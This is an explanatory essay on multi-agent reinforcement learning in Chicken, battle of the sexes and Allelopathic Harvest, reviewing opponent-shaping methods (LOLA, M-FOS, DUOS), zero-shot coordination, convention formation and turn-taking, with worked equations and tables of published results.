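Suppose for simplicity that each player learns by directly adjusting its probability of yielding. As player 1, an ordinary learner treats q as fixed and changes p by δ × ∂V₁/∂p, where δ is its learning rate and ∂V₁/∂p = 2 − 4q is the effect of yielding more often on its payoff.

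A LOLA agent assumes that player 2 is an ordinary learner, which is about to change q by η × ∂V₂/∂q. The number η is the look-ahead rate, the size of the step that the agent expects player 2 to take. The agent then adjusts p to raise its payoff after that step:

change in p = δ × [∂V₁/∂p + η × (∂V₁/∂q) × (∂²V₂/∂p∂q)].

The product after the plus sign is the shaping term. In it, ∂V₁/∂q is player 1's gain when player 2 yields more often, and ∂²V₂/∂p∂q is the effect of p on player 2's incentive to yield. The full derivative also contains a term for adapting to player 2's expected step rather than influencing it. The original method leaves this term out, but *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* includes it.

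In reference Chicken, the shaping term is η × (5 − 4p) × (−4). Since 5 − 4p is at least 1, the term is always negative and pushes the agent towards going straight. The same holds for any Chicken payoffs, because a player always gains when the other yields, and the more often a player goes straight, the more the other gains by yielding.

### One step in Chicken

Suppose both players start by yielding half the time, with δ = 0.1 and η = 0.2. This is the mixed equilibrium, so both gradients are zero for two ordinary learners. If player 1 uses LOLA, its shaping term is 0.2 × 3 × (−4) = −2.4, so its probability of yielding, p, falls by 0.24, from 0.5 to 0.26.

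Player 2 is an ordinary learner, and its policy does not change in the first step. But at p = 0.26 its gradient is 2 − 4 × 0.26 = 0.96, so it starts to yield more often. After five updates, player 1 always goes straight and player 2 always yields. Player 1's payoff has risen from 2.5 to 5, while player 2's has fallen from 2.5 to 2.

If both players use LOLA, each player's probability of yielding drops to 0.26 after the first step and 0.04 after the second. After the third, both always go straight and crash in every round. Each would gain by yielding, so the ordinary gradient is 2, but the shaping term of −4 outweighs it. Both keep going straight because each agent's update assumes that the other will start yielding.

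Two LOLA agents do not always end up like this. If one starts by yielding 90% of the time and the other 10%, they settle into opposite roles. The look-ahead rate also matters. When both always go straight, they stay there only if the shaping term outweighs the gain from yielding, which requires

η > (S − P) / [(T − P) × ((T − R) + (S − P))].

With the reference payoffs, the threshold is 0.1. It falls to about 0.06 if the crash payoff is −10 and to about 0.009 if it is −100. A worse crash makes it easier for two LOLA agents to get stuck crashing, because each agent's update gives more weight to influencing the other. These exact thresholds apply only when the agents adjust probabilities directly. In most experiments they adjust log-odds instead, and the shaping term then shrinks as the other player's choice becomes nearly certain.

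### Why the same method cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a single round of any of these games, ∂²V₂/∂p∂q equals R − S − T + P. For the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, this is 3 − 0 − 4 + 1 = 0. Neither player can change the other's incentive to defect, so the shaping term is zero.

That changes when the game repeats and players can respond to the previous round. If player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after player 2 has cooperated, player 2 gets a higher return from cooperating. The shaping term then rewards player 1 for reciprocating, and two LOLA agents can learn something like tit-for-tat. In Chicken, an agent can pressure the other to swerve by going straight, even in a single round.

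In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran LOLA in Chicken and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.09, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. In Chicken, two LOLA agents did far worse than two ordinary learners.

The formula also pushes each LOLA agent towards its own favourite in battle of the sexes. At the mixed equilibrium, each player picks its favourite with probability 3/5 and both ordinary gradients are zero. The shaping terms raise both probabilities, so the players fail to coordinate more often. In asymmetric versions, the players also disagree about which split is fair.

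### Shapers against ordinary learners

Lu and colleagues also proposed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which does not need the formula for the other player's update. It treats each episode as one move in a longer game. Before each episode, a neural network takes both players' current policies as input and outputs the agent's next one. Training rewards the network for the agent's total payoff over 100 updates by the other player, so it can learn which sequences of policies steer that player well.

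In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player gets 0 if both yield and −100 if they crash. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. Two ordinary learners averaged about zero. M-FOS scored 0.97 against an ordinary learner, which scored −1.03. With LOLA, the scores were 0.94 and −0.97. Both methods therefore got nearly the highest payoff available, while the ordinary learner lost about 1.

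Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can also steer an opponent's learning. They trained copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, to play Chicken by producing a single letter for each move. Each player scored 2 if both yielded and −5 if they crashed. If only one yielded, that player scored 1 and the other scored 3. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so its training could reward early moves for their effect on the opponent's later behaviour.

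Two ordinary learners averaged 2.00 each over ten runs, because every run settled on one of the two sets of opposite roles, and chance decided which player got the better role. When one player was a shaper, it almost always got the better role, earning 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01, while the combined payoff barely changed.

The extra information in the shaper's prompt could have caused this, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested an ordinary learner given similar counts within each episode. It got the better role in 80% of runs against an opponent that often yielded at first, but the worse role in every run against one that initially went straight more often. The shaper earned at least 2.95 whether its opponent initially yielded about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. This is good evidence that the shaper's training mattered, although it comes from one small model that could not negotiate or explain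 its intentions.

The largest comparison is a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 0 if they crash, and if only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. The tournament repeated this 128 times for each pairing of trained agents.

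Besides M-FOS and an ordinary learner, the tournament included SHAPER, which acts from a memory it keeps from match to match. LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates the other player's policy from its moves. POLA-OM adds a penalty for changing the agent's behaviour too much in one update. The researchers' method, DUOS, trains a network to produce policy updates from the agent's own experience.

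All five earned more than the ordinary learner when they played against it. M-FOS and SHAPER earned the most, about 3.9 per round, while the ordinary learner earned 0.98. LOLA-OM earned the least, 3.18, while the ordinary learner earned 2.34. These gains may partly reflect how quickly the ordinary learner yields, since it has exact access to the other player's policy and takes large learning steps. A slower learner might crash more often before learning to yield.

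### When two shapers meet

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, two LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −85.96. This means they crashed in about 86% of play, because a crash gives each agent −100, while mutual yielding and opposite roles both average zero. Lu and colleagues report that after a single update, a LOLA agent usually goes straight with high probability, and they suggest that it keeps doing so whether or not its opponent yields.

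Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with payoffs that penalize a crash much less. When M-FOS played SHAPER, M-FOS earned 0.06 per round and SHAPER earned 0.26. A round without a crash gives the two agents an average of at least 2.5 points each, so they must have crashed in about 94% of rounds. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM earned 0.40 and 0.51 against each other, which implies a crash rate between 82% and 85%.

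| Shaper and experiment | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper; ordinary learner | Two shapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, Lu and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.94; −0.97 | −85.96 each |
| M-FOS, Lu and colleagues | 0.0 | 0.97; −1.03 | −0.01 each, after training together |
| Language model, Garcia Segura and colleagues | 2.00 | 2.98; 1.01 | Not in the main experiments |
| SHAPER, Lee and colleagues | 2.5 with fixed roles | 3.92; 0.98 | 0.26 against M-FOS, which earned 0.06 |
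| POLA-OM, Lee and colleagues | 2.5 with fixed roles | 3.87; 1.04 | 0.51 against LOLA-OM, which earned 0.40 |
| DUOS, Lee and colleagues | 2.5 with fixed roles | 3.51; 1.74 | 2.92 each |

In both experiments, most shapers lost more by meeting another shaper than they gained by meeting an ordinary learner. In the tournament, SHAPER gained about 1.4 points per round over the fixed-role average and lost about 2.2 against M-FOS. With a crash payoff of −100, LOLA gained about 1 and lost about 86.

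M-FOS succeeds in some results and fails in others, probably because its training differed. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against ordinary learners, which always gave way in the end. To get the −0.01 result, Lu and colleagues started with ordinary learners but gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, which taught the agents to avoid crashing into each other. The result doesn't show whether both agents yielded or they took opposite roles, because both outcomes average zero in that game.

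### A commitment or a threat?

These results may show that shaping in Chicken amounts to commitment, like locking the steering wheel in the original dare. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, agents can predict each other's moves, and one successful shaper learned to go straight whatever it predicted. The shaper in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment also began yielding much less often early in training.

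Who moves first also matters, as it would with a commitment. M-FOS earned −0.94 against LOLA when it had to start from a random policy. LOLA was going straight after its first update, and M-FOS learned to yield. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its initial policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA fell to −1.5. LOLA would have earned −1 by always yielding, so the two must have crashed in about 0.5% of play.

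If shaping is only commitment, an agent can exploit an ordinary learner in Chicken without modelling how that learner updates. In the worked example, a player that goes straight from the start takes three updates to teach player 2 to always yield, while LOLA takes five. An agent that always goes straight would be a useful control in these experiments. A shaper that did no better than this control would have learned that refusing to yield works, but not how to steer its opponent's learning in any subtler way.

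A threat is different because the threatened action depends on what the other player does. An agent might go straight only after the other has done so, and otherwise yield or take turns. Lee and colleagues ran a test that could help separate the two possibilities, though they report it for the Prisoner's Dilemma. By the end of play against DUOS, an ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds. When they replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1%. DUOS had to keep changing its behaviour to steer the learner in that game, but in Chicken a fixed policy of going straight might work just as well.

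### Looking less far ahead

The threshold in the worked example suggests lowering the look-ahead rate as a simple remedy. Two LOLA agents with a rate below 0.1 would leave the crash, because the direct gain from yielding would outweigh the shaping term.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* tested a range of rates in Chicken, with payoffs of 30 each for mutual yielding, 40 and 0 for opposite roles, and −30 for a crash. At low rates, the agents behaved like ordinary learners and took opposite roles. At some intermediate rates, two LOLA agents most often both yielded. The paper gives average payoffs for four rates between 1 and 30, where the benefit was small. Agents with equal rates averaged 19.7 to 22.5, compared with 20 for opposite roles and 30 for mutual yielding.

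High rates led to frequent crashes only when the agents used the simplified formula, which extrapolates the other player's response in a straight line. The exact version calculates payoffs at the other player's predicted new policy. This probably helps because the probability of yielding in that policy cannot exceed 1, whereas a straight-line extrapolation can predict more yielding than is possible. Even Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a variant designed to prevent such overconfidence, led to crashes when rates were high and the agents used the simplified formula.

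However, developers may not want to choose a low rate. A LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. This gives each developer a reason to make their agent look further ahead than the other's. The advantage has a limit, since an agent with a rate of 10 earned only 1.0 against one with a rate of 3, which earned 39.4. Agents that look too far ahead rely on predictions that no longer match the other player's later updates.

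### Better predictions and gentler updates

Lu and colleagues criticise LOLA as inconsistent because each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. In the worked example, both agents always go straight. Each predicts that the other will raise its probability of yielding by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but neither probability changes.

Consistent LOLA (COLA), which Willi and colleagues introduced in 2022, addresses this by fitting both players' update rules together, so that each accounts for the other's actual rule. This would remove the false prediction that keeps the agents crashing. It wouldn't by itself settle who should yield, because two players can predict each other correctly and still prefer different outcomes. Lee and colleagues did not compare COLA with the other methods in their tournament.

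POLA-OM penalises large changes in behaviour to make learning less erratic, and in Chicken this seems to have made the agent better at exploitation. It earned 3.87 against the ordinary learner, while LOLA-OM earned 3.18. But against a copy of itself, it scored close to the bottom of the table, far below LOLA-OM. Making learning more stable can therefore lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal more reliably. These results are for one version of POLA-OM that uses small tables of probabilities, and other versions might behave differently.

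DUOS did much better with copies of itself. It averaged 2.92 per round in Chicken, close to the 3 each agent gets when both yield, even though the researchers had trained it only on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The average includes pairings between separate training runs, so it is also a modest success in cross-play. Cross-play is easier when both agents yield than when they must take opposite roles, because they don't have to coordinate on who goes straight.

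The way DUOS was rewarded explains part of this success. In about 40% of its initial training it played copies of itself, and both agents received the average of their two payoffs, which removed any conflict between them. Lee and colleagues also used payoffs that make mutual yielding the best joint outcome, unlike the reference payoffs.

DUOS also did not yield to the more aggressive methods. It earned 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER, and most of those rounds ended in crashes. The ordinary learner earned 0.98 against each by yielding.

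### Choosing a learner is another game of Chicken

Each developer must choose a learning method without controlling the other's choice. The tournament results illustrate the choice between an ordinary learner and an aggressive shaper such as M-FOS or SHAPER.

| | Other developer picks an ordinary learner | Other developer picks a shaper |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| **Shaper** | 3.9 | 0.16 |

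The entries are the first developer's average payoff. The 2.5 is for two ordinary learners, assuming they settle into fixed roles, and the 0.16 is the average for M-FOS and SHAPER against each other. The payoffs are again ordered as in Chicken (3.9 > 2.5 > 0.98 > 0.16), so a shaper is the best reply to an ordinary learner and vice versa.

The mixed-equilibrium formula implies that developers would choose the shaper 63% of the time and earn about 1.5 per round, compared with 2.5 if nobody used one. Lu and colleagues' figures for LOLA are also ordered as in Chicken, but the equilibrium share of LOLA agents is only about 1% because the payoff for a crash is so low.

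The tournament rankings also depend on who else is playing. The ordinary learner ranked fourth of six in the Chicken tournament before Lee and colleagues added SHAPER, and second of seven afterwards, although every shaper still earned more than the ordinary learner when the two met. The ordinary learner's average fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but the averages of LOLA-OM, POLA-OM, M-FOS and DUOS fell by more than twice as much, because they now had one more opponent to crash into.

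## What happens when agents trained apart meet in battle of the sexes?

Two agents that learn battle of the sexes together should choose the same concert, but agents from separate training runs will probably choose different concerts about half the time. Training methods that help agents coordinate in cooperative games with partners they have not trained with can do little in a single round of battle of the sexes, because the two agents prefer different conventions and nothing in the game favours either one. The best evidence on how larger groups deal with this conflict comes from Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which players prefer different colours of berry but get a bigger harvest if everyone plants the same one.

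### How two learners settle on a concert

Let p be the chance that player 1 picks Bach, its favourite, and q the chance that player 2 picks Bach. For player 1, Bach earns an expected 3q and Stravinsky 2(1 − q), a difference of 5q − 2. For player 2, the difference is 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3. Under the simple learning rule used earlier for Chicken, the two probabilities change on average as

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 2)

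dq/dt = q(1 − q)(5p − 3).

Suppose both players start by choosing each concert half the time. A partner who picks at random is equally likely to be at either concert, so each player does better by going to its own favourite and learns to go there more often. This continues until both choose their favourite 60% of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium. They then meet in 48% of rounds, down from 50%, and each player's average payoff falls from 1.25 to 1.2.

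The agents would stay at the mixed equilibrium only if they kept picking their favourites exactly equally often. If p and q are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 pick Bach, the sum of their log-odds of picking Bach changes at a rate of 5(p + q − 1). The pair therefore ends up at Bach if p + q starts above 1 and at Stravinsky if it starts below 1. Since p + q > 1 means that player 1 picks Bach more often than player 2 picks Stravinsky, the player that picks its favourite more often at the start gets the outcome it prefers. Near the equilibrium, a small difference in how often they pick their favourites grows by a factor of about 3.3 per unit of time, compared with 2.7 in Chicken.

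For example, suppose player 1 starts by picking Bach 51% of the time and player 2 picks it 50% of the time. Player 2 at first shifts toward its own preferred option, and its chance of picking Bach drops to about 44%. But once player 1 picks Bach more than 60% of the time, Bach is the better choice for player 2 too. After 4.5 units of time, player 1 picks Bach in 98% of rounds and player 2 in 92%.

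Learners settle into fixed roles in Chicken in much the same way. The main difference is that in battle of the sexes, two players who both give in get nothing. A faster learner has an advantage because, from an even start, it learns to insist on its preferred outcome before its partner does, and the partner then does better by giving in.

Two copies of one network coordinate more easily here than in Chicken, because they need to choose the same action. If their input doesn't identify which player they control, both copies have the same probability of picking Bach, and training moves it away from 1/2 towards 0 or 1. The copies then always match, although one still gets the smaller payoff.

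### Strangers from separate runs

If each training run settles on a convention by chance, agents from different runs match half the time and average 1.25 each, compared with 2.5 for agents trained together. In a quarter of the pairings both agents insist on their preferred option, and in another quarter both give in. Both outcomes give zero payoff, so researchers need to record the agents' choices to distinguish them.

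Agents trained apart coordinate more often when training runs are biased towards one convention. If a fraction s of runs ends at Bach, two such agents coordinate with probability s² + (1 − s)². At s = 0.9, this is 82%, and the average payoff is 2.05. However, the same side then gets the smaller payoff nearly every time they coordinate.

As in Chicken, a few runs give only a rough estimate. With three runs, strangers average either 2.5 or 0.83, never the predicted 1.25.

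Some evidence comes from the 2021 version of Melting Pot's Bach or Stravinsky game, where Leibo and colleagues tested selfish A3C agents in two scenarios with bots that kept to a fixed choice. The agents earned 8.3 and 1.7 points, while agents trained directly on those scenarios earned 14.9 and 6.5. Ordinary training therefore left a lot of room for improvement with unfamiliar partners. But the bots were designed to behave this way, so these scores do not measure how often agents from separate training runs would make the same choice.

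### Agreeing on a method but not on a convention

One response is to change how agents train. Hu and colleagues introduced the problem of zero-shot coordination, in which several designers build agents for the same cooperative game. The designers can agree on a learning method beforehand, but they train their agents separately and have no shared names for the actions. The agents then meet and play without further training. A good method should give each designer a policy that works with the others'.

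Ordinary self-play fails this test because each run settles on its own convention. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, trains an agent to do well with partners that may have broken the tie differently. It relies on a list of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the actions, observations and states that leave the game unchanged. If φ is a symmetry drawn at random and J is the expected joint reward, other-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises

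the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

The program randomly relabels the levers for each agent separately at the start of every training episode. An agent can't learn to rely on "the third lever" because its partner's third lever may be a different one.

In a variant of Hu and colleagues' lever game, nine of the ten levers still pay 1 point for a match, but the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers, but agents from separate runs rarely choose the same one. Other-play agents all choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can identify without a label. They earn 0.1 points less per match but coordinate with agents from other runs almost every time.

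Other-play also worked in Hanabi, where the symmetries are permutations of the card colours. It raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, while the self-play score stayed near 24. Among agents that also learned to predict whether cards were playable, other-play raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. In a small test with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

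### Why other-play cannot remove the conflict

Hu and colleagues designed other-play for games in which all players share one reward, so applying it to battle of the sexes takes some interpretation. Swapping the names of the concerts is not a symmetry, because it changes which match gives player 1 the larger payoff. With no symmetries to randomise over, the original version of other-play reduces to self-play, and agents trained apart still average 1.25.

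Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, extend the method to symmetries that exchange the players as well. Battle of the sexes has a symmetry of this kind, since exchanging both the players and the concerts leaves the game unchanged. If training respects it, both players must insist on their favourite with the same probability x. They match when exactly one insists, and each earns an average of

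3x(1 − x) + 2x(1 − x) = 5x(1 − x).

The expected payoff is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1.25. The best symmetric policy is therefore to pick a concert at random, which earns no more than agents from ordinary training runs get when paired. The game has no equivalent of the 0.9 lever for the agents to fall back on.

Random picking is also hard to enforce. Hu and colleagues argue that in a cooperative game, a designer can't gain by dropping other-play if the partner's designer uses it. But in battle of the sexes, two agents that pick at random earn 1.25 each, while an agent that always insists on its preferred option earns 1.5 against a random picker, which earns 1. If both agents insist, they never match and earn nothing. These payoffs are ordered as in Chicken (1.5 > 1.25 > 1 > 0), so the designers' choice of whether to keep to the agreed method is itself a game of Chicken.

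Training against a varied group of partners can make this worse. Suppose each designer trains an agent against a population in which half the partners pick Bach and half pick Stravinsky. Player 1's best reply is to always pick Bach, and player 2's is to always pick Stravinsky, so the two agents never match when they meet. Player 1 learns to always pick Bach whenever more than 40% of its training partners pick Bach.

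In cooperative games, training a population to raise its average reward may not improve how well its members coordinate, a related problem that *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (2023) calls "cooperative incompatibility". In battle of the sexes, conflicting preferences add to this problem, because a good reply to the average partner can be a poor reply to another agent trained in the same way.

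### What strangers still have to agree on

If the players meet repeatedly, both can pick at random until they match and then keep returning to that concert. On average they fail to match in one round before they succeed, so over 20 rounds each averages about 2.4 per round. Treutlein and colleagues describe an earlier method by Boutilier that works similarly for cooperative games.

Self-interested players would not pick at random, because the first match now affects every later round, which gives each player a stronger reason to hold out. In a two-round game, a symmetric equilibrium has each player insisting in 63% of first rounds, compared with 60% in a one-round game. Repetition still helps both players, but each averages 1.48 per round, somewhat less than the 1.56 they would earn if they picked at random until they matched.

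The players must also agree on what to do after the first match. They could keep going to the same concert or alternate between the two. Before the first match, both rules give both players the same expected payoff. But if one agent keeps going to the first concert while the other alternates, they match in only half of the later rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues identify this kind of failure as a general flaw in other-play, which can have several best solutions that don't work together. They suggest that this flaw explains part of the remaining gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play in one of the Hanabi tests. They prove that designers can fix it by agreeing in advance on a function that chooses among the tied solutions. But they reject this as an answer to zero-shot coordination, because the problem was meant to rule out arbitrary tie-breaks. They propose letting designers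 share high-level ideas for a learning method but not random seeds, parameters or code.

The objection is persuasive for strangers who have never communicated. It is weaker for companies that can publish a standard, since an arbitrary rule works if everyone follows it. But in battle of the sexes, a rule that picks a concert also decides who gets the larger payoff, so the companies would have to bargain over it.

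Another assumption is that all the designers know the exact game and know that the others know it. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and train agents across many coordination problems that each agent observes with some error. They report good coordination with new partners under these conditions. Small errors could matter a lot in battle of the sexes. If the designers agreed to choose the concert with the larger combined payoff, for example, a slight error in either designer's estimate could send the two agents to different concerts, because the reference payoffs add up to 5 for both.

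### Conventions that seem natural

Language models can use the names of the options as well as the payoffs, which could in principle help strangers find a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several small cooperative games. In one, the first player sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. It can give up some points to show the animal to the second player, in which case the pair earns 5 points if the second player names the animal correctly. Or it can signal with a light without giving up any points, in which case the pair earns 10 points if the second player guesses correctly and loses 10 otherwise.

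The light is useless unless both players know what it means. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as a dog, and each described its own reading as natural. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse. GPT-5.2 went from choosing the safe option about 75% of the time to about 5%. Among later models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

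Hayler and colleagues improved coordination by giving all the agents the same short text about general principles of coordination. They then consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat-and-dog game. Battle of the sexes has no safe option, so a text would have to give the agents a way to choose who gets their favourite outcome, such as a public coin toss or a rule that favours the first-named player.

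In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of language models playing battle of the sexes coordinated more often as the rounds went on, but did much worse when their prompts gave them selfish personalities. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that agents coordinated less overall when they could send messages, although the experiment used a reduced number of runs. This may be because agents can use messages to insist as well as to agree. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did well with partners that always chose one option but badly with partners that often chose the option they liked less.

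### Learning a convention that already exists

Coordination is easier if one agent is joining a group that already has a convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied how to train such a newcomer before it meets the group. Their method combines self-play with a small set of examples of the group's behaviour. Each simulated player tries to earn a high reward and also to make the observed actions likely:

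training loss = reward loss − λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the examples).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the observed action a in situation s, and λ sets the weight on the examples. Some descriptions of the method use a plus sign because they give an objective to maximise rather than a loss to minimise.

In a traffic game used to test the method, ten agents cross a grid and lose points for colliding. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one kind of group did badly when placed in the other. Given only 20 observed actions, two from each agent, the method learned the convention of the group it observed. Imitating the same 20 actions without self-play did not produce an agent that drove well.

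The examples only need to show which convention the group uses, and self-play can then learn the rest. Examples can also lead an agent to a convention it would almost never find by itself. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, ordinary training never led two agents to hunt together, but agents given enough examples of hunting often learned to do it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly conflicting interests to future work, but the equations suggest the method could also work in battle of the sexes. Along the line p + q = 1, the players' rewards do not push them towards either concert overall, so even a small weight on examples of Bach moves the pair towards Bach. A newcomer that prefers Stravinsky would also choose Bach, because it would get 2 points for joining the group and none for holding out.

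However, the method makes the newcomer adapt to the group's existing convention, so the newcomer gets the smaller share if that convention favours the other side. It also doesn't help two agents from groups with different conventions, since each may have learned its own group's convention perfectly.

### Many players and one crop

Allelopathic Harvest extends the same problem to a larger group. In the current Melting Pot version, sixteen players share a map with 348 berry plants, initially split equally between red, green and blue. Eight players earn 2 points for eating a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight earn 2 for green. Players can change the colour of unripe plants with a beam.

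The chance that an unripe plant ripens in a given step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If players eat the berries as soon as they ripen, a map with a single colour therefore produces about 1,211 berries in a 2,000-step episode, three times as many as one with three equal colours. The table shows roughly what each player could earn if all players ate the same number of berries, took their favourite colour where possible, and lost no time to planting.

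| Colours on the map | Each player who prefers red | Each player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| One third each of red, green and blue | 42 | 42 |
| Half red, half green | 76 | 76 |
| All red | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 151 |

Everyone gains if the map is no longer split equally among three colours. But a group that accepts the other's colour does no better than it would if half the map were its own colour. So it has less reason to give in than a player in battle of the sexes, where both players get nothing if both hold out.

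Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, used an earlier version in which the ripening rate rises much more steeply, so a single colour is better for every group. They used 24 players, all independent learners, with five colours and usually four groups with different favourites. They note that with two colours and two groups, the game would be strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky.

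### Which colour wins?

In a long experiment with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 players, the largest group's favourite, red, became the main crop. At first each group planted its own colour. Then the players that preferred blue began planting red, and those that preferred yellow followed. The largest group had fewer than half the players, so it needed this help. In other runs too, a large leading group seemed necessary for a high yield but did not guarantee one.

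Besides group size, rewards and brightness also affected the outcome. In a test with groups of 16 and 8, the smaller group could shift the map towards its own colour if its members got a very large reward for eating it. When four groups were equal in size, Köster and colleagues could make a colour win by brightening it on the screen. Brightness did not affect the rewards, but the agents' visual networks responded more strongly to the brighter colour.

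The brightness result suggests a way for agents trained apart to coordinate. If separate training runs all settle on the brightest colour, their agents will already share a convention when they meet. Köster and colleagues did not pair agents from different runs, so this remains to be tested. This convention would also give the larger share to whichever group happened to prefer the brightest colour.

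Starting conditions can outweigh preferences, so a convention can persist even if everyone would prefer to replace it. When every plant was yellow at the start, four groups with different favourites left the plants yellow and got the maximum harvest. Yellow survived even when all 24 players preferred red. Any player that started planting red would have given up time and fast-growing yellow berries for a few slow-growing red ones.

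### Who pays for the convention?

The smaller groups spend time planting a colour they like less, and then earn 1 point for each of its berries while the largest group earns 2. Players who plant are also at a disadvantage to those who don't, because anyone can eat the resulting berries without having helped. Players free-ride in this way even when they all want the same colour. In that case, they stopped planting once about 58% of the map was one colour, although converting all of it would have benefited everyone.

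Letting players punish one another did not solve the problem. Each player had a beam that could temporarily remove another from the game, but groups established a convention more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues disabled it. Players could also use the beam to compete for nearby berries, so using it did not necessarily support a shared rule.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues got a better result by changing the agents. Their agents could see a public record of who had punished whom and what the target looked like at the time. Each agent learned to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of, and received an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. Chance patterns in early punishments then grew into a shared norm. In two games, including Allelopathic Harvest with two groups of eight, this reduced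 free-riding and increased the average reward.

The two results are compatible. Punishment seems to help if agents direct it at the same behaviour, and the second experiment gave them a motive to do so. But that motive does not make the norm fair. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that a norm can leave the group worse off than another norm would have, and a group that punishes green planters will do so even if half its members prefer green.

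### Joining the majority

Köster and colleagues also tested whether agents could switch conventions quickly. They trained 12 networks with different favourite colours and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the most common favourite varied. The agents did not learn to recognise the majority and change the colour they planted to match it. They kept to the one convention they had learned over many episodes, which is likely to cause trouble when they meet a group with a different one.

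In a Melting Pot scenario that tests this directly, four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green. The newcomers are too few to change the main crop, so they do best by accepting green. By the same calculation as in the table, each could earn about 76 points on an all-green map, but only about 66 if they kept a quarter of the plants red and ate all the red berries themselves. A minority of this size therefore gains by conceding, although a group that makes up half the players would not.

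In a companion scenario, the twelve bots tend to plant red, which is also the four agents' favourite, so the agents can profit from following the convention. Their best possible score is 151 points, about twice as high as in the first scenario. An agent that always plants red could do well here and badly in the first scenario, so researchers need both scores to tell whether it has learned to follow a majority or only to pursue its own favourite.

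## Do learning agents discover turn-taking?

Players who meet repeatedly can take turns, so that neither is stuck with the smaller payoff. They need to remember only one round to do this, and neither gains by breaking the pattern. But in experiments, simple learning agents took turns only with a longer memory, very long training or a change to the rewards. The evidence from deep learning is limited.

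### Why turn-taking suits these games

With the reference payoffs, taking turns gives each player an average of 3.5 in Chicken and 2.5 in battle of the sexes, the same as with a shared coin. Players who alternate don't need a coin because they can tell whose turn it is from the last round.

Alternation also gives players less reason to hold out at the start. If a pair in battle of the sexes keeps returning to the first concert where they meet, one player earns one point more than the other every round. If they alternate, their totals never differ by more than one point.

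In some versions of Chicken, such as Leibo and colleagues', mutual yielding gives a larger total payoff than turn-taking. Agents that don't alternate in such a game may have learned to yield to each other instead, which is the better arrangement.

### A rule that needs one round of memory

In Chicken, two players can alternate by following a simple rule. If they made different moves in the last round, each switches. If they made the same move, each goes straight with probability 1/2. In battle of the sexes, players who met last time both go to the other concert, and players who missed each other each pick at random.

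The random choice settles who goes first. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the pair loses one round on average before alternation begins. Without it, the players may never coordinate. If two Chicken players each reverse their last move after a crash, they both yield, then crash again, and so on, for an average payoff of 1.5. In battle of the sexes, two players who start at different concerts and always switch never meet.

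The table shows what happens if a player breaks the rule once and then follows it again. The last column includes later rounds, which the player is assumed to value as much as the current one.

| Game and turn | Payoff for following the rule | Payoff for breaking it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, turn to go straight | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Chicken, turn to yield | 2 | 0 | 4.75 |
| Battle of the sexes, own favourite | 3 | 0 | 5.25 |
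| Battle of the sexes, partner's favourite | 2 | 0 | 4.75 |

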